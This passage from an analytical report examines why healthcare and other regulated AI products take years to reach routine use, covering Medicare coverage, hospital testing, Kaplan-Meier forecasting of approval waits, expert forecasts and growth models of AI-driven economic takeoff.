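Company size predicted coverage much better than the quality of the evidence did. Five years after authorisation, 68% of products from companies with at least 200 employees had nominal coverage, against 19% of products from smaller companies. Both figures are somewhat too low because they count products authorised in 2018 and 2019 as uncovered at five years, although the study could not follow them that long. Thirty-nine of the 64 products had gold-standard evidence, which for a treatment means a randomised trial. After three years, 26% of these had coverage, against 24% of the rest. By five years the figures were 49% and 28%, but the overall difference in the timing of coverage was not statistically significant. With only 64 products, the study could easily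 have missed a real benefit from better evidence.

Large companies may do better because they can afford specialists. One organisation told GAO that it paid a consultant more than $250,000 over two years to work with CMS on its request. Large companies may also choose products that are easier to cover. If CMS can finish only about four national analyses a year, some of the money applicants spend on consultants just moves them ahead of other applicants.

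Some of this delay serves a purpose. FDA trials often include few older patients with several illnesses, so Medicare has reason to ask whether a device helps them. One of Sexton's co-authors, Josh Makower, is a leading advocate of faster coverage and owns stakes in several device companies, as MedTech Dive pointed out. His advocacy and investments don't make the counts wrong, but the study treats faster coverage as desirable and doesn't measure the harm that Medicare's caution prevents.

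### What had changed by late 2026

The US government has tried to close this gap several times. A rule published in January 2021 would have given immediate Medicare coverage, for up to four years, to devices in the FDA's "breakthrough" category for important new technology. CMS repealed it before it took effect, partly because little was known about the risks to Medicare patients, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*. A smaller scheme, meant to take up to five devices a year, began in 2024. CMS paused it for new candidates in April 2026 to concentrate on a replacement called RAPID (CMS, 2026).

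RAPID would save time by overlapping the FDA's review with CMS's coverage decision. Under CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026), an August proposal, the agency would agree with the FDA and the manufacturer, before the main trial, on which results would justify coverage. CMS would then publish its proposed decision on the day the FDA authorises the device and aim to finish 60 or 90 days later, depending on the device's risk class. The pathway takes effect only once CMS publishes a final notice.

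RAPID would help few AI products. Newberger and Lenz (2026) point out in *RAPID Device Coverage* that it excludes most devices on the 510(k) route, which is used by nearly all AI devices and has been used by more than 40% of authorised breakthrough devices. An earlier programme in which the FDA and CMS review a device at the same time has produced only two successes since 2011. ACR's *RAPID Coverage Pathway Detailed Summary* (2026) adds that imaging software would have to improve patients' health, not just diagnostic accuracy. For the lung program, that might mean following patients long enough to show that fewer of them died, so the company could lose more time before authorisation than it saved afterwards. CMS also proposes to review RAPID devices first when it is short of staff, which would lengthen the wait for other devices.

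Billing codes for AI have multiplied faster than payments. A code identifies a service on a claim, and the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* explains that it lets an AI service pass through the records and claims systems hospitals and insurers already have. The AMA maintains the main set of codes and takes 12 to 15 months to create one. It says its 2027 edition adds 10 codes related to AI, for a total of 43. But at the start of 2026 only three AI devices had a permanent code, while more than 20 had temporary ones, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Temporary codes track how often doctors use a service and typically don't guarantee payment, as ACEP (2026), the emergency physicians' association, warns its members. Medicare paid only about a third of radiologists' claims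 for AI software between 2018 and 2023, even for services it had approved for payment, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes a July 2026 proposal to treat diagnostic software as its own class of outpatient service. The proposal covers 36 codes and would keep payments close to their 2026 level. However, Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls it a "holding pen" because CMS has not chosen a long-term method.

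Medicare will pay hospitals up to $137.53 extra per inpatient case in fiscal year 2027 when they use BriefCase-Triage, a program that flags abnormalities on CT scans, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. That is 65% of the program's average cost, so the hospital still pays about $74 a case. The same rule makes such payments harder to get in future. It ends an easier route that required new technology to show only that it was costly, according to the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026).

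CMS is also testing a ten-year payment model that pays digital health companies according to how their patients do. It expanded the model to more chronic conditions in September 2026 (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). A company paid this way has less need for a separate price for each program it uses.

Many AI tools can avoid the wait for coverage. If a program saves a radiologist an hour a day, the hospital can pay for it out of the savings, without a billing code or a Medicare coverage decision. Sexton and colleagues left out software that fell outside Medicare's benefits, so their figure of 5.7 years is weak evidence about tools of this kind. The figure applies best to products that improve care but add to a hospital's costs.

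### Inside the hospital

After the security review, the contract and the connection to patient records are done, a hospital should test the program on its own patients before doctors rely on it. This test is often silent, meaning that nobody acts on the program's output. Staff training comes next, and monitoring continues while the program is in use. Security and legal checks can overlap, but a silent test can't start until the connection works.

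Few studies measure how long these steps take for AI, but University College London researchers studied one case in England's National Health Service. In 2023 the service launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest diagnosis into 66 hospital trusts. The researchers found that contracting took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. The researchers attributed this partly to busy clinicians and old computer systems that differed between hospitals. The programme already had funding but lacked staff with time to do the work. Hospitals can hire more technicians, but it is harder to use money to get more time from the radiologists who have to choose, test and learn the system.

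Hospitals are most tempted to skip local testing, and Epic's sepsis program shows why they shouldn't. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 stays in their own hospitals in 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. The program raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one case. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the program scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

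A program that works correctly can also give a higher share of false alerts in a new hospital if fewer patients there have the disease. Suppose it catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 80 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, so just over half its alerts are false. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have the disease, it flags 16 sick patients and 98 healthy ones, so about six in seven alerts are false. A regulator cannot do this calculation for every hospital in advance.

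The length of a local test depends on how many cases the hospital sees. A hospital that sees five cases a week needs 20 weeks to collect 100. Testing on old records is quicker, but it only works if the records don't reveal the diagnosis, as Epic's did. In 2022 Epic revised the program and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. This should make it more accurate, but it adds work at every site. Different hospitals can do that work at the same time.

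Buying from a supplier whose software is already installed avoids much of the work of negotiating a contract and connecting systems. In a 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and most of those had models from the company that supplied their records system. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients. Some hospitals therefore adopt AI quickly partly by skipping this testing, which would have exposed the sepsis program's faults.

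### Firms that need no permission

Regulation's share of the delay is hard to isolate in hospitals, because even their internal checks partly reflect fear of lawsuits and inspectors. An advertising agency or a furniture shop can start using a chatbot today without regulatory approval. If approval were the main obstacle to AI, we would expect nearly all such firms to be using it by now.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

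The Census survey counts firms, so a corner shop has the same weight as a bank, while Gallup counts people, including those who use AI without telling their employer. Neither shows how many firms would benefit from AI, and a firm that has looked at it and found no use for it isn't delayed. But most American firms need no permit to use a chatbot, and four years after the release of ChatGPT only about one employee in six uses AI daily, so abolishing every approval process would not bring AI into routine use everywhere at once. The higher share among computing firms suggests that skills and the amount of work already done on a screen also matter.

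### Redesigning the work

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for such lags in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share did not reach half until around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

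In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine. At first many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. But this layout required new buildings, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still worked.

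If a hospital's radiologists read every scan as before and then check an AI program's result, the program may catch some extra cancers, but it adds to their work. The hospital would save a lot of time if the program handled clearly normal scans on its own and radiologists read only the rest. Before that can happen, somebody has to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer, how the hospital charges for a scan that no doctor has read, and what the radiologists do with the time saved.

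The comparison has limits. Electricity was expensive in the early years, so some of the forty years was spent waiting for cheaper power rather than better factories. Software is much easier to rearrange than a building. AI can also help with its own installation, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. AI can write the code that connects it to the records system, answer the security questionnaire, analyse the local test and teach the staff. An AI agent that works through the same screens and emails as an employee may need hardly any redesign.

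This objection is strong for the parts of installation that consist of work. In the invented example, purchase and training took nine months, including four months of the hospital's own work. If AI did that work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 5.4 months. Most of the remaining time would be spent in queues for people who have to make decisions. If those people also used AI, and their queues and reading time fell by a factor of ten, the total would be 1.8 months, including the one month that the law requires for competing bids.

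AI helps less when people disagree about the new arrangement. Radiologists may refuse to give up reading normal scans, and managers may not want to be the first to remove a long-standing check. Some problems with a redesigned process also appear only after months of use with real patients.

New organisations can avoid some of this, as owners of new factories did when they planned the building around electric motors. A new accounting firm has no old habits to change, so it can give most of its routine work to AI in its first week and take customers from slower rivals. A new hospital needs a building, licences, several hundred staff and contracts with insurers before it can treat anyone, so existing hospitals face much less pressure from new competitors.

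## Turning approval records into forecasts

Most of the steps between a working AI system and its routine use leave records that a forecaster can use to estimate how long the next product will take. The forecaster finds past products that went through the same steps, sees how long they took, and adjusts for whatever has changed. Finding the right past products is the hard part, because approval records leave out a lot.

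Suppose a company has a program that reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's chance of developing heart failure within a year. The company and program are invented, but several of the past durations are real.

### Choosing the comparison cases

There are usually few close comparisons. If the heart program has a predecessor on the market, it belongs with the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024, which took a median of 151 days. If it has none, it belongs with the nine De Novo devices, which took a median of 372 days. Nine cases give only a rough idea of the typical wait. Even if they are a random sample, we can say with 96% confidence only that the true median lies between the second-shortest and second-longest waits.

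When choosing past cases to forecast from, the cause of a delay is often a better guide than the technology. The heart program's study has to wait for patients to fall ill, so it will probably run more like a heart trial than like a test of other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that AI coding assistants were widely used by software developers within one to four years of release. That is a good comparison for an AI tool that office workers can start using today, but a poor one for a program that needs a clinical study. Writing down the reason for each comparison before looking up how long it took helps guard against picking only the cases that give the expected answer.

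Many official approval records also start late. The review of TerraPower's reactor took 18 months from formal acceptance of the application, but the company had announced the design 43 months before it applied. If an agency returns an incomplete application and the company resubmits it, the record may show only the second wait. A forecaster using such a record has to estimate the earlier months separately.

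Some products never reach the agency. Say 100 companies start a study, 60 of them apply, and the agency approves 45. The agency can truthfully report that it approves three quarters of applications, but a company just starting its study has a 45% chance of approval. The agency's files won't show this, because they contain nothing about the 40 companies that gave up.

### Counting the cases still waiting

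A record that lists only approvals makes waits look shorter than they are. For example, ten companies might have applied for approval of similar products. The agency approved six of the products after 8, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 30 months. Two other companies have been waiting for 24 months, and two for 36. The median among the six approvals is 13 months, but four of the ten companies have already waited much longer than that.

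The four undecided applications are censored cases, and a forecaster shouldn't drop them or treat them as having ended today. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, published in 1958, includes each one for as long as its history is known. At each approval, the forecaster calculates what fraction of the companies waiting just before it were still waiting just after. Multiplying these fractions up to a given month gives the estimated share still waiting after that month.

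| Month | Waiting just before | Approved | Fraction that went on waiting | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 33% |

The share falls to half at month 20, so the estimated median is 20 months instead of 13. Between months 20 and 30, the number waiting drops from five to three without any approvals because the two 24-month cases leave the calculation. They count in every row up to month 20, but their outcomes after month 24 are not yet known.

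With ten cases, a single outcome can change the estimate a lot. If the application approved at month 20 had still been undecided at month 24, the estimated median would rise to 30 months. The data also can't show when three quarters of applicants will have approval, because the estimated share still waiting never falls to 25%.

The method assumes that undecided applications have the same prospects as others that have waited equally long. This assumption fails if the most recent applicants have weaker products, or if an analyst counts withdrawn applications as undecided. If the two companies at 24 months had withdrawn, the agency would have approved six of ten applications by month 30, or 60%, not the 67% calculated from the table.

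The correction can be large in real data. For novel devices seeking Medicare coverage, the median time was less than three years among those that succeeded, but the estimate for all of them is 5.7 years. The correction matters most for new routes, where the first approvals are bound to be quick. For example, FedRAMP's first full Class C certificate came so soon after the route opened that no slower review could have finished by then.

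### Adding the steps together

Adding up the median times for each step usually gives too short a total. Suppose a step takes 2 months six times out of ten and 12 months the other four times. Its median is 2 months and its average is 6. If two such steps follow each other and are independent, the total is 4 months 36% of the time, 14 months 48% of the time and 24 months 16% of the time. The median total is therefore 14 months, although the two medians add up to 4. The average total is 12 months, which is the sum of the two averages.

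Overlapping the steps saves less time than one might hope, because the project must wait for the slower one. If both start on the same day, the project takes 2 months when both are quick and 12 months the other 64% of the time. With five such steps running at once, the chance that all are quick is only 8%.

One cause can also delay several steps. If a staff shortage slows either both steps or neither, completing them in sequence takes 4 months 60% of the time and 24 months 40% of the time. The average is still 12 months, but the worst case is two and a half times as likely as it would be if the delays were independent.

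On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state. The order applied only to California, but Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that within a week Waymo had stopped freeway driving in all five areas that had it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A forecaster who treated the five areas as independent would have given this almost no chance. But the cars share software, so a fault that concerns regulators in one state is a reason to stop everywhere.

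### A forecast for the heart program

This forecast covers the time from when the program works on the company's own recordings to when doctors at the first hospital use it routinely. The hospital pays from its own budget, because new Medicare coverage could add years. For each step, the company has a one-in-ten chance of finishing before the low figure and a one-in-ten chance of finishing after the high one. All figures are in months.

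| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study start-up | 4 | 8 | 14 | Heart-trial sites: median 255 days, fastest tenth 106 |
| Enrolment | 6 | 12 | 24 | Guess, given a median of 18 for company-sponsored phase III trials |
| Follow-up | 12 | 12 | 12 | The program predicts one year ahead |
| Analysis and application | 3 | 5 | 9 | Guess |
| FDA review | 5 | 12 | 20 | Medians for 510(k) and De Novo devices; the high figure is a guess |
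| Purchase, local testing and training | 5 | 9 | 18 | Guess, given the overruns in England |

The columns add up to 35, 58 and 97 months. These totals would be right only if the steps always ran fast or slow together. If the steps are independent, a quick one will often make up for a slow one, so the range should be narrower.

The steps' average times add up to the project's average whether or not the steps are independent. A common rule of thumb estimates a step's average by adding 30% of the low figure, 40% of the middle and 30% of the high. This gives 13.8 months for enrolment and about 63 for the whole project. The same weights give each step's variance, a measure of its spread. If the steps are independent, their variances also add up, and the project's low and high cases are about 48 and 78 months.

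The truth is probably between these extremes, because a badly organised company will be slow at several steps. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of steps (0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together), the low, middle and high cases are about 42, 61 and 84 months. The 0.3 is a guess, but leaving out the correlation would mean assuming it is zero.

This table shows how the forecast changes if the fixed time falls, if the other steps speed up, or both:

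| Change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 61 | 84 |
| The FDA accepts 6 months of follow-up | 36 | 55 | 78 |
| Every step except follow-up runs twice as fast | 27 | 37 | 48 |
| Both of these | 21 | 31 | 42 |
| Old recordings replace the new study | 18 | 31 | 46 |

Cutting follow-up by six months saves about a tenth of the total time today, but would save about a sixth once the other steps run twice as fast. Fixed time therefore matters more to a forecast as AI speeds up everything else.

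The last row assumes that hospitals have old recordings from patients whose later health is known, and that studying them takes two to six months. This removes only 12 months of fixed time but shortens the middle case by 30 months, because the company no longer has to set up study sites or enrol anyone. The forecast then depends mainly on whether the FDA accepts such evidence. A forecaster who gives that a 30% chance should present both forecasts with their probabilities, since a single average would hide how much depends on the FDA's decision.

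### What the expert panel expects

Another way to forecast adoption is to ask people who know the field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first three surveys of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The surveys drew on a panel of 339 experts. The table gives each group's median forecast.

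| Question | Starting level | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 0% | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2030 | 4.1% | 18% | – | 10% |

The experts disagree widely behind these medians. For driverless rides, the middle half of them gave answers from 10% to 40%.

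Murphy and colleagues date the 0.27% to the end of 2024, but it comes from dividing Waymo's rides in April 2025, about 250,000 a week, by an estimated 13.6 million US ride-hailing trips a day. If total trips stay the same, driverless rides would have to double every 11 months from April 2025 to reach 20% by the end of 2030, or every 14 months to reach the superforecasters' 8%.

Waymo at first kept pace with the experts' forecast. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that it reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, 11 months after reaching 250,000. But on 17 November Waymo still reported only "over half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000, because Waymo's fleet and mileage have kept growing. That would be about 0.6% to 0.7% of US trips. By then Waymo needed about 830,000 rides a week to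 match the experts' forecast and about 645,000 to match the superforecasters', so it now looks closer to the superforecasters' forecast.

Growth is also uneven across the country. According to Hubbard, California had about 357,000 driverless Waymo rides a week in September, a record for the state. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that more than nine in ten adults nationwide have never ridden in one.

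The number of cars may limit the 2030 figure more than permits do. In November, Waymo's recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles. At 600,000 rides a week, that is about 134 rides per car. At that rate, a 20% share, or about 19 million rides a week, would take more than 140,000 cars, and even 8% would take about 57,000. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, enough for nearly 3%. Other companies' cars also count towards the share, and Waymo could get more rides out of each car, but factories would have to expand very quickly to reach 20%.

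Experts in this field have been too optimistic before. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, another expert survey, the expected dates for most uses of driverless vehicles had slipped by one to two years on average since 2023. Bengio and colleagues interpret expert views more cautiously and write that driverless deployment will "still be limited in 2030", which is a loose description of a median forecast of one ride in five.

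Approval records provide more evidence about the drug forecast. Murphy and colleagues gave the panel average durations from 6,151 successful phase transitions between 2011 and 2020. Phase I took 2.3 years, phase II 3.6, phase III 3.3 and approval 1.3, for a total of 10.5. Averages can be added, but these cover a different group of drugs in each phase, since many that passed phase I failed later. They also leave out drugs that stalled.

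The 2040 question counts drugs approved in 2039 and 2040. At 10.5 years from entering trials to approval, these drugs will enter trials around 2029, so the panel was mostly forecasting which drugs companies will start testing within the next few years and how well those drugs will sell.

The panel's short-run drug forecast is hard to reconcile with the same record. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 1.6% of sales in 2027. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and the question covers two years of approvals, so 1.6% corresponds to one or two drugs with average sales. But the question counts only drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. Such a drug would have to go from discovery to approval in about five years, less than half the average time for trials and approval alone. Some panel members may have been thinking of drugs discovered with older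 AI methods.

Drugs also face obstacles after approval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They blamed poverty and inadequate health systems for the high number of deaths.

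Approval records are of little use for forecasting work hours, because most employees need no regulator's permission to use a chatbot. The main problem with this forecast is its starting point. The panel was shown 2%, but a later version of the same study put the figure at 4.1%. Going from 2% to 18% in six years requires growth of over 40% a year, while starting from 4.1% requires about 28%. Experts who reasoned from growth rates might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the later figure.

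Forecasters seem to have been too cautious about what AI can do. Murphy and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025.

The panel may have repeated the mistake in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

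That survey was also the first to repeat one of the panel's original questions, which asked about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates. The panel had apparently not updated its forecast for driverless rides.

Experts seem to have underestimated AI's abilities while, so far, overestimating the spread of driverless rides. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of its capabilities with one of its diffusion. If an expert is too cautious about capabilities and too optimistic about diffusion, the two errors may partly cancel out. The evidence on diffusion is still thin, though, because it comes from one company less than a third of the way through the forecast period.

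### Three to five extra years for healthcare AI

Bengio and colleagues also write that healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs "three to five additional years" before widespread deployment. They attribute the delay to regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Their only reference for this is *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis.

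A single article from 2022 is a weak basis for a forecast made in 2026. It predates the FDA's authorisation of 168 AI devices in 2024. Bengio and colleagues also don't say how many products the figure covers or whether it includes products that never reached patients, so three to five years may be the usual wait only for products that did.

The start and end points of the period being measured are also unclear. "Human-level accuracy in research settings" could mean a good result on old scans or a finished study on new patients. The invented lung program reached its first hospital 60 months after the prototype but only 26 months after the patient study ended. "Widespread deployment" is just as vague, and it can come long after use at a first hospital, as it did in England's programme for chest diagnosis.

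Three to five years therefore seems plausible for a program that has already completed its patient study and that hospitals can pay for from their own budgets. It looks too short for a program like the heart one, which in the middle case takes just over five years to reach its first hospital. For a device that needs new Medicare coverage, the estimated median wait for coverage alone is more than five years.

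## What slow approval implies for takeoff and diffusion

A five-year wait for one heart program does not by itself make the whole economy slow to change. People who expect AI's economic effects to be gradual usually get from single products to the economy in four steps:

1. High-stakes sectors, such as medicine, transport and energy, need permission before they can use new AI systems.
2. Getting permission takes some fixed time.
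3. The rest of the economy depends on these sectors and can't grow much faster than they do.
4. So AI will change the economy gradually, however quickly its abilities improve.

There is fairly good evidence that these sectors need permission and that permission takes some fixed time. It is much less clear that these sectors hold back everything else, or that a delay of a few years adds up to decades of slow growth.

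### The normal-technology argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is meant to hold even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up".

As part of their evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these programs use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses modern AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are harder to test in advance. Safety is probably part of the reason, but another may be that simple methods predict such behavior nearly as well.

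A fixed delay by itself postpones progress without slowing it. Suppose AI tools for hospitals improve by 20% a year, and every version takes five years to reach the wards. Hospitals get this year's version in five years and next year's in six, so from then on their tools also improve by 20% a year.

Delay causes slow growth only if each version depends on what people learned from using the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it usually does. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop in which better technology produced better data, which was then used to improve the technology again. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. If every round makes a product 50% better, one-year rounds improve it by 50% a year,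 and five-year rounds by only about 8% a year.

Such a loop can also speed up once the product is good enough. Waymo took 11 years to open its service in Phoenix, but its weekly rides later grew 25-fold in under two years. So two slow decades of development are weak evidence that a technology will take decades more to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted a little. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, would not be an exception to slow diffusion. But *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani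 and Narayanan, 2026) treats bottlenecks such as clinical trials as the "starting point" of analysis and asks how to make drug testing faster. If that effort succeeds, Narayanan and Kapoor's original forecast that diffusion will take decades becomes less likely.

### Can AI remove the obstacles itself?

Some reply that sufficiently capable AI will overcome the obstacles to its own deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, suggests that AI might adapt to the job, whereas people had to rearrange factories around electric motors. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further, reducing the whole dispute to whether AI can learn to do everything a human can do, but better.

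That can't be the whole dispute, because some delays, such as the wait to see whether a nodule grows, don't come from a lack of ability. Very capable AI might find a substitute for that wait, such as a blood test that predicts growth, but as with any surrogate endpoint, long studies would first have to validate it before every similar product could use it. So this reply is probably right about the long run but too optimistic about the first several years.

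Another reply is that competition will change the rules. Second Thoughts mentions nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the law as Uber ignored taxi rules. If they gain a large enough advantage, cautious rivals have to follow them or lose.

This works better when the people who make the rules feel the loss. Uber's passengers could put pressure on officials because they lived and voted in the cities whose rules it broke. A country that approves cancer software a year early may save lives, but it draws very few patients from hospitals elsewhere, so foreign regulators feel little pressure to follow. War creates far more pressure, as Ukraine's two-week drone approvals show.

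Economic rivalry between countries probably falls between these cases. Suppose one country relaxes its rules and grows by 8% a year instead of 3%. After one year, its economy is about 5% larger than it would have been, and its rivals can easily attribute the difference to luck. After ten years, it is 61% larger, and most governments would want to find the cause.

Accidents, by contrast, tend to lead to tighter regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

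### How far slow sectors hold back the rest

Suppose the sectors that need no permission produce 70% of output and grow by 20% a year, while the sectors that need it produce 30% and grow by 2%. If the sectors are separable, meaning that people can use the output of one without the other, total growth starts at

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

If each sector needs the other's output in fixed proportion, as a car needs four wheels, the fast sector's extra output is useless until the slow one catches up, so growth is only about 2%.

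Real economies lie between these extremes, and economists describe where with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the slow sector's output becomes 1% more expensive relative to the fast sector's, buyers shift the ratio of the quantities they use by σ percent towards the cheaper output. At zero they don't shift at all. A standard formula for total output is

output = (0.7 F^ρ + 0.3 S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

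F and S are the output of the fast and slow sectors, each set to 1 today. The formula gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Growth in year 20 | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (separable) | 14.6% | 18.4% | 19.7% | 27.3 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5 |

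Growth starts above 12% in every row except the last, then slows at low elasticities because the fast sector's output becomes cheap. With σ = 0.5, that sector's share of spending falls from 70% to about 31% in ten years, so its 20% growth adds less to overall growth each year. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

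In these figures, slow sectors do little to prevent an early surge and matter most after about a decade. But if approval delays products by five years, the first AI tools for those sectors would be in use by then, and the sectors might no longer be growing at 2%. The gradualist argument is therefore strongest if high-stakes sectors stay slow for decades, which requires the long learning loops that Narayanan and Kapoor describe or some other obstacle.

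Nobody knows the right elasticity of substitution for this question. It is probably low in the short run for some pairs of inputs, such as computing and electricity, since a data centre without power produces nothing. Over a longer period, people find ways around most shortages.

### Regulation and explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give about even odds that this century will see widespread AI automation followed by world economic growth of more than 30% a year.

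One of their models shows how much a surge could raise output even if AI cannot do everything. In the model, a fraction f of tasks cannot be automated cheaply. AI supplies practically unlimited amounts of the other tasks, and all existing workers and machines move to the ones that aren't automated. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 1/f² when σ = 0.5. With that value of σ, output rises 100-fold if a tenth of tasks resist automation and about 11-fold if 30% do.

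Whether such a rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. An 11-fold rise over about nine years averages 30% growth a year. If slow approvals spread it over 25 years, growth averages about 10% a year, which is still several times the world economy's normal rate.

The model makes two generous assumptions. It assumes unlimited simulated workers, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the world's computing hardware when they wrote could run at most perhaps 100 million. It also assumes that everyone can move to the tasks AI can't do, but extra workers don't shorten steps that take a fixed time. Their evidence on elasticity, which ranges from 0.45 to 0.87, concerns capital and labour, so it may not apply to regulated and unregulated sectors.

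Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They argue that the gains would be enormous and that governments would fear falling behind their military rivals. Better algorithms would also make powerful AI cheaper to train, so enforcing a limit on training would take more and more surveillance. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. They also cite Britain, which banned the export of some industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers.

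These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI from being developed, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could enforce approval requirements. A hospital can't easily use an unapproved cancer program and bill an insurer for it. Enforcement is fairly cheap when the regulator has to watch a few thousand hospitals and airlines rather than every computer. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact. They doubt that it could hold growth at historical rates for several decades, which would take a much larger obstacle than a five-year approval process.

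The Foundation for American Innovation's critique is more about economics than rules. The foundation argues that growth models of this kind depend heavily on returns that don't diminish, and that whatever is essential and hard to improve limits growth. It expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year for long.

### Research inside the laboratories

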